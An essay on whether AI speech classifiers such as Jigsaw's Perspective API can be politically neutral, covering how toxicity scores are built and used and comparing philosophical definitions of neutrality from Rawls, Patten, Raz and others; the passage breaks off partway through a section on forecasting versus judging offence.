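# Value-neutrality in AI systems that judge human speech

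## How machines judge what people say

A speech classifier is a program that gives a piece of text a score or a label, such as "toxic" or "hateful". Newspapers, forums and social media platforms use classifiers because people post more comments than staff can read, and AI chatbot companies use them to check what their own systems write. The makers of these programs often want them to be neutral between political and moral outlooks, so that opponents in an argument are treated equally. Whether a classifier can be neutral depends on where human judgement enters its construction, and it enters at several points.

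The best-documented example is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a number between 0 and 1. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between its developers and women who had been targets of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. Jigsaw concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations, and that moderation could therefore widen free expression. According to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, published at the launch in 2017, many news sites had closed their comment sections because sorting the comments took too much money and labour. Nieman Lab reported that the first partners were The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia.

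At its peak, Jigsaw's Perspective API handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 research papers that use or study it and called it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. Jigsaw is closing the service on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company said that AI had advanced and that demand for a standalone tool had fallen. It offered no direct help with moving to a replacement.

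### From a definition to a score

Building a classifier starts with defining what it has to measure, which researchers call the construct. Perspective's main construct is toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make people leave a discussion". The service scores insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity separately.

The definition combines a judgment about the comment (it is rude) with a prediction about readers (they will leave), and a comment has to meet both conditions to count. At the launch, the comment had to be likely to make "you" leave, but on the later website, in Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, "you" became "someone". People applying the later wording have to guess how others would react instead of reporting how they would react themselves.

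A program that learns from examples cannot directly use a definition in words, so its makers next pay or ask people, called annotators, to label texts. Rieder and Skop report that, for Perspective's toxicity model, at least ten crowd-workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". The workers first had to pass a test on comments with known answers. They saw each comment without the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into a single label.

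The instructions to these workers differed from the published definition. According to Rieder and Skop, they described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". As Hartmann and colleagues point out, annotators could therefore label a comment toxic either for its rudeness alone or because they expected people to leave, while the public definition requires both. An annotator following the instructions could mark as toxic both a crude joke that offends nobody in the thread and a courteous argument, that another commenter's marriage ought to be illegal, which may well drive someone away. Neither meets the published definition, because the joke drives no one away and the argument is polite.

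It is less clear how much of Perspective's data this mismatch affects. The project's website, Conversation AI, also described the score with an "or". But Jigsaw slides hosted by Data Council show that annotators of a later set of about two million comments answered a question that kept the two conditions together. The labels behind the service are therefore based on two different constructs, and website operators who receive a score cannot tell which one produced it.

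That later set came from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017. One comment, "haha you guys are a bunch of losers," has a toxicity label of 0.8936 in *toxicity probability*, a table on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. That is the score 42 "toxic" votes out of 47 would give. Most comments had fewer raters, usually 3 to 10 from a pool of almost 9,000, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. Raters often agree less closely than this. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85% of comments.

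Training turns labels into a program. A model is a large set of adjustable numbers that together convert a text into an output, *p*, between 0 and 1. For each example, the training procedure compares *p* with the label, *y*, and shifts the numbers a little so as to reduce a penalty. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, used a standard penalty called cross-entropy:

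−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If *y* is the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, this penalty is smallest when *p* equals *y*. For the comment about losers, an output of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and an output of 0.894 gives the minimum, 0.34. After training on enough examples (Lees and colleagues had 38 million, most of them English), the model can estimate what share of annotators would call an unlabelled comment toxic.

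The model makes that estimate only from patterns in the text. Jigsaw's first experiments used only the words a comment contained. The 2022 version processes the text byte by byte, which makes it more robust to odd spellings and emoji, but it still doesn't take into account who is speaking to whom. Early versions rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic, because words for often-abused groups appear so frequently in abusive comments. The developers had listed "topic neutrality" among their values, by which they meant that people can discuss controversial subjects in good faith. To fix the error, they drew up a list of 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles containing those terms to the training data as examples of non-toxic text. According to Rieder and Skop, this worked for the terms on the list. Making the list required deciding which groups needed protection from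 the error, and Rieder and Skop noticed that it covered ethnicity, sexual orientation, age and disability but had no markers of social class.

The meaning of the finished score is disputed. According to Perspective's documentation, as a user quoted it on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Scores are well calibrated if such statements match real frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues deny that Perspective's scores are well calibrated. Jigsaw adjusted them against an artificial collection in which half of the comments were toxic, unlike any real comment section, so eight in ten readers may not find a comment with a score of 0.8 toxic.

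Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as belonging to the category. Jigsaw's public competition on the Civil Comments data used 0.5, and the default in Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, an add-on for news sites, was 0.8. If the model's score for the comment about losers were close to its label, a site using Coral's default would reject it. The add-on also warned authors, so the commenter might have had a chance to reconsider.

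### Rules in plain language

A classifier of this kind learns its definition from the labels in its training data. A forum that wants to allow swearing but ban mockery of beginners would have to collect new labels and retrain the classifier, or use the existing score that comes closest to its rule.

A newer method avoids this by using a language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots. The operator writes a policy prompt, a rule in ordinary language that describes what to flag, and sends it to the model along with the comment. The model then outputs whether the comment breaks the rule. To change the construct, the operator edits the rule. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two models whose weights anyone can download, work this way. Hartmann and colleagues see an advantage in this method but observe that whoever writes the prompt now chooses the definition, and that operators track changes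 to their prompts no better than Jigsaw tracked changes to its models. Annotators also still influence the results, since language models learned what words like "mockery" cover from human writing and human ratings.

The closure of Perspective is pushing some sites towards general-purpose language models. When users of the forum software Discourse asked what would replace their Perspective add-on, they were told it would be one of these models with some automation around it.

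### What people do with the verdicts

Removing comments is the most visible use of the scores, but Perspective's developers advised against automating it because the models made too many errors. They suggested using the scores to help human moderators decide what to look at first. The New York Times worked with Jigsaw on such a tool, which lets moderators sort comments by score and deal with them in batches. A site can also use scores to make comments less prominent without deleting them. Jigsaw's experimental browser extension, Tune, let readers set how much toxicity to see on YouTube, Reddit and other platforms.

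Other tools give commenters feedback before their comments appear. The Spanish newspaper El País used Perspective in this way. Results from the online game League of Legends had encouraged Jigsaw. Rieder and Skop recount that 92% of players there changed their behaviour after automatic warnings about sexist or abusive remarks. A current example is Respectify, a small commercial plug-in for WordPress sites. It analyses a comment before publication and, if the comment seems unhelpful, shows the author feedback and lets the author edit it. The site's owner chooses the checks, which include relevance to the topic and "dogwhistles", coded phrases that sound innocent to most readers but carry a message to a few. Respectify's makers describe the feedback as teaching and reject the word censorship. Advice is milder than deletion, but telling a commenter that his phrase is a dogwhistle attributes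 to him a hidden meaning he may not have intended.

Developers of language models also use Perspective outside comment sections. They run it over the text from which a model will learn and discard what scores too high. They also test the finished model by giving it the openings of sentences and scoring how it completes them. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering on the project, said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used the test. She warned that filtering is easy to overdo because abuse clusters around certain identities, and removing it can remove much of what the model would have learned about those identities. Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, so the filter strips them out, and a test that relies on the same scores cannot reveal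 the loss. People whose comments are rejected by a website may find out and complain, but nobody is notified when a filter drops a sentence from a training set.

### Forecast, appraisal and action

A verdict of "toxic" can involve a forecast, an appraisal and an action, and arguments about speech classifiers go wrong when they confuse the three. A forecast is a claim about how some group of people will react to a statement. An appraisal is a claim that a reaction is warranted, or that the statement is wrong. An action is what someone does with the classifier's score, such as removing the comment, ranking it lower or asking its author to reconsider.

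For "haha you guys are a bunch of losers", the three mostly coincide: people will dislike it, they have reason to, and few would miss it. Political speech is harder to judge. H2O, a collection of open casebooks, cites a 2017 Engadget article by Violet Blue about sentences that Perspective had rated as highly toxic, including "people will die if they kill Obamacare". Obamacare is the popular name for a 2010 US law that extended health insurance. Republicans in Congress were trying to repeal it in 2017.

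If someone posts that sentence under a news story about the repeal vote, one forecast would be that a fifth of the readers who favour repeal will take it as an accusation and stop commenting. A researcher could show the sentence to such readers and count how many react that way, and people of any party could accept the count. The high score can't replace that count because it is a model's estimate, and the words "die" and "kill" may have raised it only because they are common in threats.

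Even if the forecast is right, it does not show whether the offended readers have good grounds for offence. That depends on whether repeal would lead to deaths, and on whether it is fair to say so this bluntly to people who weigh expense and liberty differently. A supporter of the law may hear a truthful warning where an opponent hears a smear, and the number of readers who leave does not show which of them is right. Rieder and Skop similarly complain that the word "toxicity" does not distinguish trolling from justified outrage.

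The decision whether to publish a comment can go against both the prediction of how readers will react and the judgment of whether it is fair. An editor might expect a comment to drive readers away, think it unfair, and publish it anyway because the comment section is for arguing about laws. The moderator of a support group for cancer patients might think the same comment entirely fair and hold it back, because frightened people do not come there to argue about laws.

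Perspective's documentation presents the score as a forecast of how likely a reader is to perceive a comment as toxic. But the forecast also contains an appraisal, because the reaction it predicts is itself a judgement that something is rude or unreasonable. The other half of the definition, that people will leave the discussion, is more plainly a forecast, and the evidence on it is mixed. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, and a study of Twitter in which toxic conversations drew more replies than others. Neither finding quite refutes Jigsaw's definition, since a person can leave one discussion and stay on the site, or leave while others join in. But the findings make it doubtful that a toxic comment has one typical effect on readers.

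A forecast can also be about what someone else will do. The New York Times gave Jigsaw 16 million comments that Times moderators had already handled, and Jigsaw used them to train a model. The model's "likely to reject" score predicts whether one of those moderators would reject a comment. Other news outlets have used this score to promote high-quality discussion. These outlets adopt the newspaper's judgments of comments and its sense of what its comment section is for, although they receive only a probability.

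With a policy prompt, the wording of the rule determines what kind of claim the model has to make. If the rule is "Flag comments that most readers would find insulting," the model has to predict how readers would react. Under the rule "Flag comments that are unfair to the people they describe," it has to judge the comment itself, so it would need a view on whether the sentence about Obamacare is fair.

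## What neutrality could mean, and why anyone wants it

Operators who do not want a classifier's judgments to reflect a position on health insurance, or on any other political issue, usually say that the classifier should be neutral. "Neutral" has at least five meanings here, and a rule can satisfy one while violating another. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about a classifier and still disagree about whether it is neutral.

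Political philosophers drew most of the distinctions while arguing about whether a state may favour some "conceptions of the good", meaning views about what makes a life worth living, over others. John Rawls, the American philosopher at the centre of that debate, wrote that neutrality may mean the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine rather than another". A comprehensive doctrine is a whole religious or moral outlook. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same sentence but reaches a conclusion about chatbots.

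### Five meanings

Suppose a newspaper opens comments under a story about a bill to halve immigration. Supporters of the bill post 400 comments in total, and so do opponents. The editors write a policy prompt telling a language model which comments to flag for removal.

In its most demanding sense, neutrality means that no value judgement enters the rule or its verdicts. No rule meets this standard, which resembles the much-disputed ideal of value-free science. For example, editors who flag insults but not spelling mistakes have taken a view about what comments are for.

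*Liberal Neutrality* (Patten, 2012) defines the other four for states. A state breaks neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy to make a particular conception of the good more or less successful. The editors break it if they choose a rule to help one side of the immigration argument. A state breaks neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for a policy includes a judgement about the worth of a particular conception of the good. The editors break it when their reason for a rule assumes that one contested outlook is better than another.

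A state violates neutrality of effect when its policy leaves one conception of the good more successful than its rivals, relative to some baseline, and it doesn't compensate the rivals. Patten instead proposes neutrality of treatment, which a state violates when its policies accommodate some conceptions more than others. A classifier that is neutral in Patten's sense gives the same verdict to statements that differ only in the side they take. It would either keep both "Anyone who backs this bill is a bigot" and "Anyone who opposes this bill is a traitor" or remove both.

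The rules in the table show how these four meanings differ. In this example, 60 of the supporters' comments and 20 of the opponents' contain insults, supporters write longer comments, and both sides mention crime equally often. The last column shows how many comments from each side remain under each rule.

| Rule, and the editors' reason for it | Aim | Justification | Treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
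| Flag every insult, so that readers can follow the argument | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Flag only insults to opponents of the bill, because most subscribers oppose it | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Flag any claim about immigrants and crime, because fear of immigrants is an unworthy outlook that a decent paper does not air | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Flag comments over 300 words, to weaken the supporters as a favour to a political party | fails | passes | passes | fails |
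| Flag the 20 most insulting comments from each side, so that both lose equally | passes | passes | fails | passes |

A rule can be neutral in its aim but not its justification, or the reverse, only in unusual cases. The editors who ban talk of crime do not care whether fear of immigrants spreads or fades, as long as it stays out of their paper. The editors who limit length have no opinion about immigration, but they want one side to lose because they are repaying a debt.

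The rule that protects only opponents of the bill has the same structure as Patten's main example, an established church. Legislators who don't know whether the majority's religion is true may still make it official because they expect this to give the state more authority in the eyes of many citizens. Their reason has nothing to do with the worth of the religion, yet most people would call the policy partial. Patten concludes that tests of intention count too many partial policies as neutral. Commercial publishers can nearly always pass such tests, since "our subscribers prefer it" is not an opinion about immigration.

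Tests of effect have the opposite fault, because almost no policy passes them. Even legal protection for basic liberties makes it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to flourish, since people can't be forced to stay in them. Patten takes this argument partly from Will Kymlicka. Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989) answers critics who said that the liberal state leans towards individualistic ways of life, and argues that three versions of the charge misread liberal theory. Rawls also gave up on equal effects because he thought them impracticable.

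A sports field illustrates Patten's alternative. A local authority opens the field to any team sport. Crowds turn up to play softball, but too few people like cricket to form a team. Softball benefits far more from the decision, but few people would say that the authority took sides, because it gave everyone the same permission. A rule that flags every insult also treats everyone the same. It removes 60 comments from one side and 20 from the other because the two sides behaved differently.

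To equalise the losses, the editors have to treat similar comments differently. If they flag the 20 worst from each side, 40 insulting comments by supporters stay up and none by opponents do. Treatment can also be unequal even when it doesn't change the thread. If a warning box appears only to supporters and they all click it away, it still burdens only one side.

Neutrality of treatment has its own difficulty because someone must decide which statements differ only in the side they take. "Bigot" and "traitor" look like a pair. "Immigrants are parasites" has no obvious partner, because "supporters of the bill are parasites" attacks people for their opinion, not for where they were born. *Improving AI-mediated Hate Speech Detection* (Behrensen, 2023) describes a harder case from Kenya, where political allegiance follows ethnicity closely. Hate speech rules usually protect ethnic groups but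 not political camps, and moderators there struggle to tell which a comment is about. Patten concedes that his test needs a measure of what each side receives that does not depend on how well each side then does. A philanthropist dividing a gift between two charities can count money, but moderators have no such unit, so they need a prior judgment about which differences between statements matter.

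Patten also lists three ways a state can treat outlooks equally, and each has a counterpart in moderation. The state can withdraw and apply only general rules, as it does when it separates itself from churches. A publisher comes close to this by giving readers filters they set themselves. The state can also provide what nearly everyone needs, such as a fire service, much as a moderator removes spam. Or it can help each group in a comparable way, building a skateboard park for some residents and a swimming pool for others. A moderator takes this third approach by keeping one list of slurs against immigrants and another of slurs against people who want fewer immigrants, and has to judge when the two lists are comparable.

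### A stricter definition

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, set a higher bar in a chapter on "neutral political concern" in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) quotes his definition, under which a person is neutral between two parties only if he can affect how they fare, helps or hinders them equally, and does so because the effect is equal. Raz calls this principled neutrality. Someone who affects both parties equally for unrelated reasons has only by-product neutrality. In the table, the editors who remove 20 comments from each side are neutral on principle, while the ban on talk of crime is neutral between the two sides only as a by-product.

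Raz thought principled neutrality was an illusion. One of his arguments uses the example of a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay trades with neither country, but it could sell a useful commodity that only one of them lacks. If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay must start selling to that country to be neutral. But in the ordinary sense of the word, a country gives up its neutrality if it starts supplying one side with militarily useful goods after the fighting begins. Whether Uruguay is neutral therefore depends on the baseline, meaning the situation its conduct is compared with. Raz held that there are always several baselines and no rational reason to prefer one.

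The rule against insults has the same problem. Compared with an unmoderated thread, supporters of the bill lose 40 more comments than opponents. If the baseline is what each side was entitled to post, neither side loses anything, because nobody was entitled to insult people. And if insults had driven away a hundred opponents before the editors acted, opponents are still worse off than they would be in a thread that nobody had left. Wojciech Sadurski, a critic of Raz, proposed settling such cases by asking what the parties could rationally expect at the start. By that test, people could perhaps complain about the filter if they had joined an unmoderated forum, but not if they had joined a moderated one. Iwasa replies that rational people can form different expectations in the same circumstances. This surely applies to forum users who only skim the terms of use.

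Raz also distinguishes narrow neutrality, which covers only what the parties want because of their conflict, such as weapons, from comprehensive neutrality, which covers everything that bears on the conflict, including food. A classifier could be neutral in only the narrow sense if it gave identical scores to slogans for and against the immigration bill but marked down the everyday dialect in which many people on one side write, as Perspective does with African-American English. This kind of error makes it harder for people who write in the dialect to take part in arguments on any topic.

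### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that true political neutrality in AI is neither attainable nor always desirable. By neutral they mean impartial, "not favoring some political viewpoints over others". They don't specify whether this applies to a system's aims, its justifications, its treatment of viewpoints or its effects, and different premises of their argument concern different ones.

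Critics of neutrality begin with the claim that no stance is free of positions. Being neutral means affirming particular values, such as tolerance and civility, which favors some viewpoints over others. The legal scholar Michael Perry, whom Iwasa quotes, goes further. He argues that theocrats and Stalinists also have a conception of politics, and that no argument for neutral politics is neutral between theirs and the liberal one. This rules out neutrality in the sense of freedom from all values. Whether it also rules out neutrality of justification depends on how far back the chain of reasons must stay neutral.

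Patten thinks neutrality can rest on values that are not themselves neutral. He calls it a "downstream" value because people derive it from other values. The United States might stay neutral between Denmark and Norway to keep the friendship of Sweden, and its conduct would still be neutral. An outlook that rejects the underlying value has no claim to neutral treatment. A commenter who says that immigrants should have no voice in the thread contradicts himself if he complains that the editors deny him a fair chance to speak. Fisher and colleagues themselves allow that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance.

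The premise is a bigger problem for speech classifiers than for chatbots, however. A chatbot can describe an immigration bill without mentioning civility, but civility is often what a classifier measures. People who believe that demands for politeness protect the comfortable will not accept "keep the discussion civil" as a neutral reason. Their objection doesn't rule out neutrality of treatment, because a classifier can still apply a contested standard of civility equally to both sides of the bill.

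Fisher and colleagues also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since moderate views between left and right are themselves positions. They cite a related argument by Iwasa. If one citizen wants a quantity of −4 of some good and another wants 6, a state that supplies 1 is equally far from both. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, the state gives him exactly what he wants, and no other quantity is equally far from all three. Iwasa adds that the state could come closer to neutrality by supplying a quantity nobody wants, such as 1,000. This is true only if the three distances are compared as ratios, because the difference between the best-served and worst-served citizens' distances grows from 5 to 10.

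This argument applies to anyone who must pick a point on a scale that people disagree about. A chatbot that gives an opinion on how many immigrants to admit must pick one. A classifier that enforces a rule against insults takes no position on the number of immigrants, but its operator must still choose a threshold for removing comments. Some readers would remove comments that score above 0.5, others only those above 0.9, and every setting in between has its supporters. Because there is no neutral midpoint, no threshold can satisfy everyone equally, but the operator can still apply the same one to both sides.

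Fisher and colleagues argue that a system cannot become neutral by doing nothing either, because inaction favours the stronger side. The claim is plausible for comment sections, where the side with more people, or with more tolerance for hostility, may drive out the other if nobody intervenes. But this shows that inaction affects the two sides unequally, not that it treats them unequally. Iwasa, whom they cite here too, repeats Alan Montefiore's story of a father whose two children each ask for his support in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win. Iwasa concludes that the father may be neutral but is unfair to the weaker child, and Raz used the story to show that neutrality differs from fairness. A publisher who leaves a thread alone can likewise be neutral in treatment, aim and justification, and still have a duty to intervene.

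Fisher and colleagues also argue that nobody can establish whether an attempt at neutrality has succeeded, because nobody can be sure of a policy's consequences or read a decision-maker's mind. This is a fair warning about effects and aims, but it would show only that observers cannot confirm neutrality, not that it is absent. It also has much less force against neutrality of treatment, since anyone with access to a classifier can submit "bigot" and "traitor" sentences and compare the scores without knowing what its makers intended.

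The last part of the argument is technical. The people who write the training data and rate the outputs have political views and bias both, usually unintentionally but sometimes on purpose. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a short policy version of the paper, says that nobody can build an AI model without biased human input. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average may still lean one way in a particular answer. A conventional classifier avoids this randomness because it gives the same text the same score each time.

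Biased inputs make perfect neutrality of treatment unlikely, but they don't rule out improvement. Jigsaw partly fixed Perspective's mishandling of identity terms, and Fisher and colleagues grant that newer methods have reduced bias along specific dimensions. They claim that nobody can currently remove bias completely, but a classifier's remaining difference between the two sides could still be too small to matter for most purposes.

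Stanford HAI adds that what looks neutral to one person may look biased to another, so there may be no form of neutrality that everyone would recognise immediately. Jonathan Stray, a researcher on AI and political conflict, still defines neutrality by what opposing sides will accept.

### Degrees of neutrality

Fisher and colleagues quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose to approximate it. Iwasa reads the same chapter as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality between conceptions of the good. Both readings make sense. Departures from neutrality vary in degree, but people can measure them only from a baseline, and Raz saw no rational way to choose one.

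An operator can still choose a baseline and state it, for example that polite comments from both sides should be flagged equally often. By that baseline, a classifier that wrongly flags 9% of polite comments by supporters of the bill and 3% of those by opponents is less neutral than one that wrongly flags 5% and 4%. Someone who prefers a different baseline can object to this one, but would still have to agree that the second classifier comes closer to meeting it.

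Fisher and colleagues' own experiment shows how a choice of this kind affects a measurement. They put 3,000 versions of political opinion questions to several chatbots and wanted each answer to set out the reasonable views. Llama 3.3 took a side in 8.1% of its answers and DeepSeek's R1 in 20.8%. For statements drawn from the UN's declaration of human rights, they wanted a direct answer instead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in 68.8% of those cases, which they counted as a departure from the desired behaviour. The researchers had decided beforehand that immigration levels are open to debate and human rights are not. The percentages depend on that decision, which is a moral one even though most readers will agree with it.

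Fisher and colleagues propose eight approximations of neutrality, designed mainly for chatbots. Three suit a classifier well. Uniform neutrality means that the system responds in the same way whoever is asking and whichever politician or party the question concerns, which comes close to neutrality of treatment. It works less well when the speaker's identity changes the meaning, as when gay people reclaim a slur. System transparency means publishing how a system leans and where the lean may come from. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" covering the training data and the make-up of the teams that built and tested the system. Neutrality through diversity relies on there being many systems with different slants. For comment sections, this would mean that sites use different classifiers, but for years a large part of the field used the same one, Perspective.

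Other chatbot approaches to neutrality fit classifiers only in part. A chatbot can refuse a question and leave the user's situation unchanged, but a classifier that declines to score a comment passes the decision to a moderator or lets the comment through by default. Reasonable pluralism, which for a chatbot means setting out all reasonable viewpoints, could become several scores for one comment, each predicting a different group's reaction. Output transparency, which for a chatbot means labeling a particular answer as biased, could become a note to the author of a comment identifying the rule it triggered and whose standard that rule reflects. Reflective neutrality, which means mirroring each user's own leaning, can work for a filter on one reader's screen, as with Jigsaw's Tune, but not for a decision to delete a comment for everybody. Avoidance, which means replying with something related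 that does not answer the question, has no use in a classifier because nobody can act on a score for a different comment.

### Reasons to want it

The right meaning of neutrality depends on the deeper values that make people want it, according to *Neutrality, Political*, an entry in New York University law school's online repository. Zellentin (2009) adds in *Neutrality as a Twofold Concept* that what neutrality requires depends largely on context.

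Scale is the most distinctive reason to want neutrality of treatment in speech classifiers. An editor with a slant affects one newspaper, and readers can compare it with another that leans the other way. A slant in a system as widely used as Perspective would push discussions on many websites in the same direction, and few of the people writing there would know that the sites all used it. This reason weakens as sites move to different tools.

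Fisher and colleagues list more general reasons for neutrality. It leaves people free to make up their own minds, and it is fitting where reasonable people disagree and nobody can easily know which view is best. It also suits systems that serve the general public, much as broadcasters and universities adopt standards of balance. Reasonable disagreement supports neutrality of justification most directly. If the editors cannot show a fair-minded supporter of the bill that his outlook is worse, they should not base a rule on the assumption that it is.

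Patten's own argument is about fairness. He imagines a local authority that puts a special tax on lacrosse to help pay for schools, because lacrosse fans are so keen that they will pay it and keep playing. Everyone benefits from the schools, but lacrosse fans bear the extra cost. Patten says that the tax denies them a fair opportunity to live by the conception of the good that they happen to have. A classifier that wrongly flags one side's polite comments more often than the other's has a similar fault, because all readers enjoy the calmer thread while that side loses more of its lawful, polite comments.

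Patten considers unfairness of this kind more serious when it touches religion, sexuality, family or art, partly because it can tell people that they are less than full members of the community. A religious reader whose polite comment about marriage is marked "toxic" may well take that message from the label. Patten's example of such a message is a state's refusal to let same-sex couples marry, so a gay reader may take the same message from the comment if the site publishes it. Both readers have a real concern about their standing, so that concern alone can't settle what the editors should do.

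Trust is a more practical reason. Tools that ask authors to reconsider their posts work only if the authors take the advice seriously. A supporter of the bill who believes the tool favors his opponents will read its advice as an attack, however sensible it is. But trust depends on what people believe about a system, so even a neutral classifier may be widely distrusted if one side receives more warnings because it posts more insults.

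### Reasons against it

Critics' main objection is that neutrality protects people who already have the advantage. Fisher and colleagues mention arguments that a neutral stance has worsened racism in the United States and helped the stronger nation in international conflicts. In the immigration thread, "go back where you came from" can frighten an immigrant whose right to stay is uncertain, but is merely odd when said to a citizen whose family has lived in the town for centuries. A rule that gives both remarks the same score ignores their different effects.

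Defenders of neutrality can accept much of this. Neutrality of treatment applies to statements that differ only in the side they take, and these two also differ in the threat they carry. The editors can flag any remark that tells people they have no right to live where they do, whoever makes it. Such a rule will remove more comments from one side, but neutrality of treatment allows that. Critics may answer that the outcome now depends on which harms the rule covers, and that people with more influence usually make that choice. They are right, and applying the rule equally cannot fix this. But weighing the same words differently according to which group most needs protection requires somebody to rank the groups and keep the ranking up to date for millions of strangers.

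Patten treats neutrality as a strong reason rather than a prohibition, so another aim can override it if that aim is weighty enough and nothing less partial would achieve it. If a thread had become so hostile that immigrants had stopped posting, the editors could give them special protection for a time. They would still owe an explanation to the people the exception burdens.

A different objection, from Fisher and colleagues, is that the reliability of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a system that insists on balance may have to include falsehoods. This is a serious problem for a chatbot that summarises a debate. It matters less for a classifier of insults, which can recognise "traitor" as an insult without determining whether immigration lowers wages. But the problem returns if the rule mentions accuracy, because the editors may find that an even-handed rule against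 false claims removes far more from one side than from the other.

Many forums do not want to be neutral. A refugee charity may close its forum to arguments for deportation, and a party that campaigns for lower immigration may want only its own supporters on its site. Fisher and colleagues note that people may prefer systems that express a political opinion, and that companies have free speech rights. A society with many forums that take sides may well serve its members better than one in which every forum follows the same balanced rule. The usual reply is that visitors should be able to tell when a forum takes sides, as they can on a party's site. A general newspaper that applied the party's rule without saying so would deceive its readers.

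### Companies and states

Fisher and colleagues take their definition from writing about governments and say in a single sentence that the principles also apply to private actors such as AI developers. Extending the principles this way needs more argument than that. Patten says that governments have a general reason of fairness to be neutral which "does not apply in the same way to individuals", and his examples show why. A local authority taxes people who have no choice about paying and spends the money on other people's pastimes. A newspaper that rejects a comment takes no one's money by force, and the commenter can write elsewhere. In the United States, the First Amendment bars the government from restricting speech because of its viewpoint, but it does not bind a private newspaper. Rawls came to limit even the state's neutrality to the essentials of a constitution, which would hardly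 include the rules of a comment section.

The contrast is weaker for the largest companies. Behrensen, drawing on the legal scholar Kyle Langvardt, describes corporations as having immense and effectively unchecked power to censor. The freedom to post elsewhere is of little use to a politician if the people he needs to reach are all on one platform. The case for neutrality is therefore stronger when a company is larger and harder to leave. It is also stronger for a supplier whose scores thousands of forums rely on than for any one of those forums. A supplier might reasonably offer a classifier that treats both sides of the immigration bill alike and let the refugee charity add its own rule.

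Which meaning of neutrality is worth asking of a company also depends on the company's motives. Behrensen reports that after Elon Musk cut moderation at Twitter, abuse drove users away and made the platform much less attractive to advertisers. A company that moderates to keep its advertisers can easily satisfy neutrality of justification, however its filter treats either side. Its critics will learn more by comparing how the filter treats matching statements.

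Sometimes a government is behind a company's moderation. Behrensen cites research on Germany's Network Enforcement Act and the EU's code of conduct on hate speech, which gave platforms so little time to remove content that they effectively had to use automated detection. When a platform deletes a comment because a government has required it, the commenter can use the full argument for state neutrality against the law, even though a private company's classifier picked out the comment.

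## Predicting that people will be hurt and judging that they are right to be

An operator who would rather not judge who is right in an argument could use a classifier that only forecasts how people will feel when they read a comment. Feelings are facts, and opponents who agree on nothing else can agree on how many readers a comment upset. This is the most promising argument that a classifier can be neutral, and it has four steps:

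1. The classifier forecasts how many people in some group will feel hurt by a comment.
2. Whether they will feel hurt is a matter of fact, which anyone can check.
3. Stating such a fact does not favour one political or moral outlook over another.
4. Everyone has a reason to avoid hurting people, so an operator who uses the forecast to hide or discourage comments favours no outlook either.

The first step describes a program that few people have built. Perspective predicts judgements of rudeness more than feelings. Developers also correct their models to fit values they hold. In *Interpreting Social Respect*, Hutchinson, Pittl and Mitchell (2019) call machine learning "descriptive" when it reproduces the patterns in its data and "normative" when developers add data or constraints to express values they believe ought to hold. They collected positive statements that people from marginalised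 groups had written about themselves, and used them to probe two versions of Perspective's toxicity model. The first version moderately associated even these statements with toxicity. The association was much weaker in the sixth version, which Jigsaw had corrected for bias.

If few readers object to "I am a gay man", lowering its score makes the score a more accurate forecast of their reactions. But on a forum where most members did object, an accurate score would be high, and a developer who lowered it would no longer be forecasting reactions. Someone could still build a classifier that predicts hurt by showing comments to members of a named group and training a model on how many say they felt hurt.

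The second step holds as long as the forecast names the group whose reactions it predicts, though choosing that group raises its own difficulties. Researchers can test the claim that a joke about the Pope would hurt 60% of practising Catholics and 5% of atheists, but not a bare score of "hurtful: 0.6", because it doesn't specify a group. The third step also holds for any single forecast. The problem arises at the fourth step, when the operator acts on the number.

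### Two meanings of "offensive"

Part of the argument's appeal comes from an ambiguity in words such as "hurtful" and "offensive". They can name a response-dependent property, which a thing has because of the response it tends to produce. Fumes are nauseating if they tend to make people feel sick, and nobody asks whether the sickness is justified. In this sense, a comment is offensive to a group if it is disposed to offend members who read it in ordinary circumstances. A comment that nobody has read can have this disposition, just as a glass that never breaks can be fragile. A classifier could estimate how strong the disposition is.

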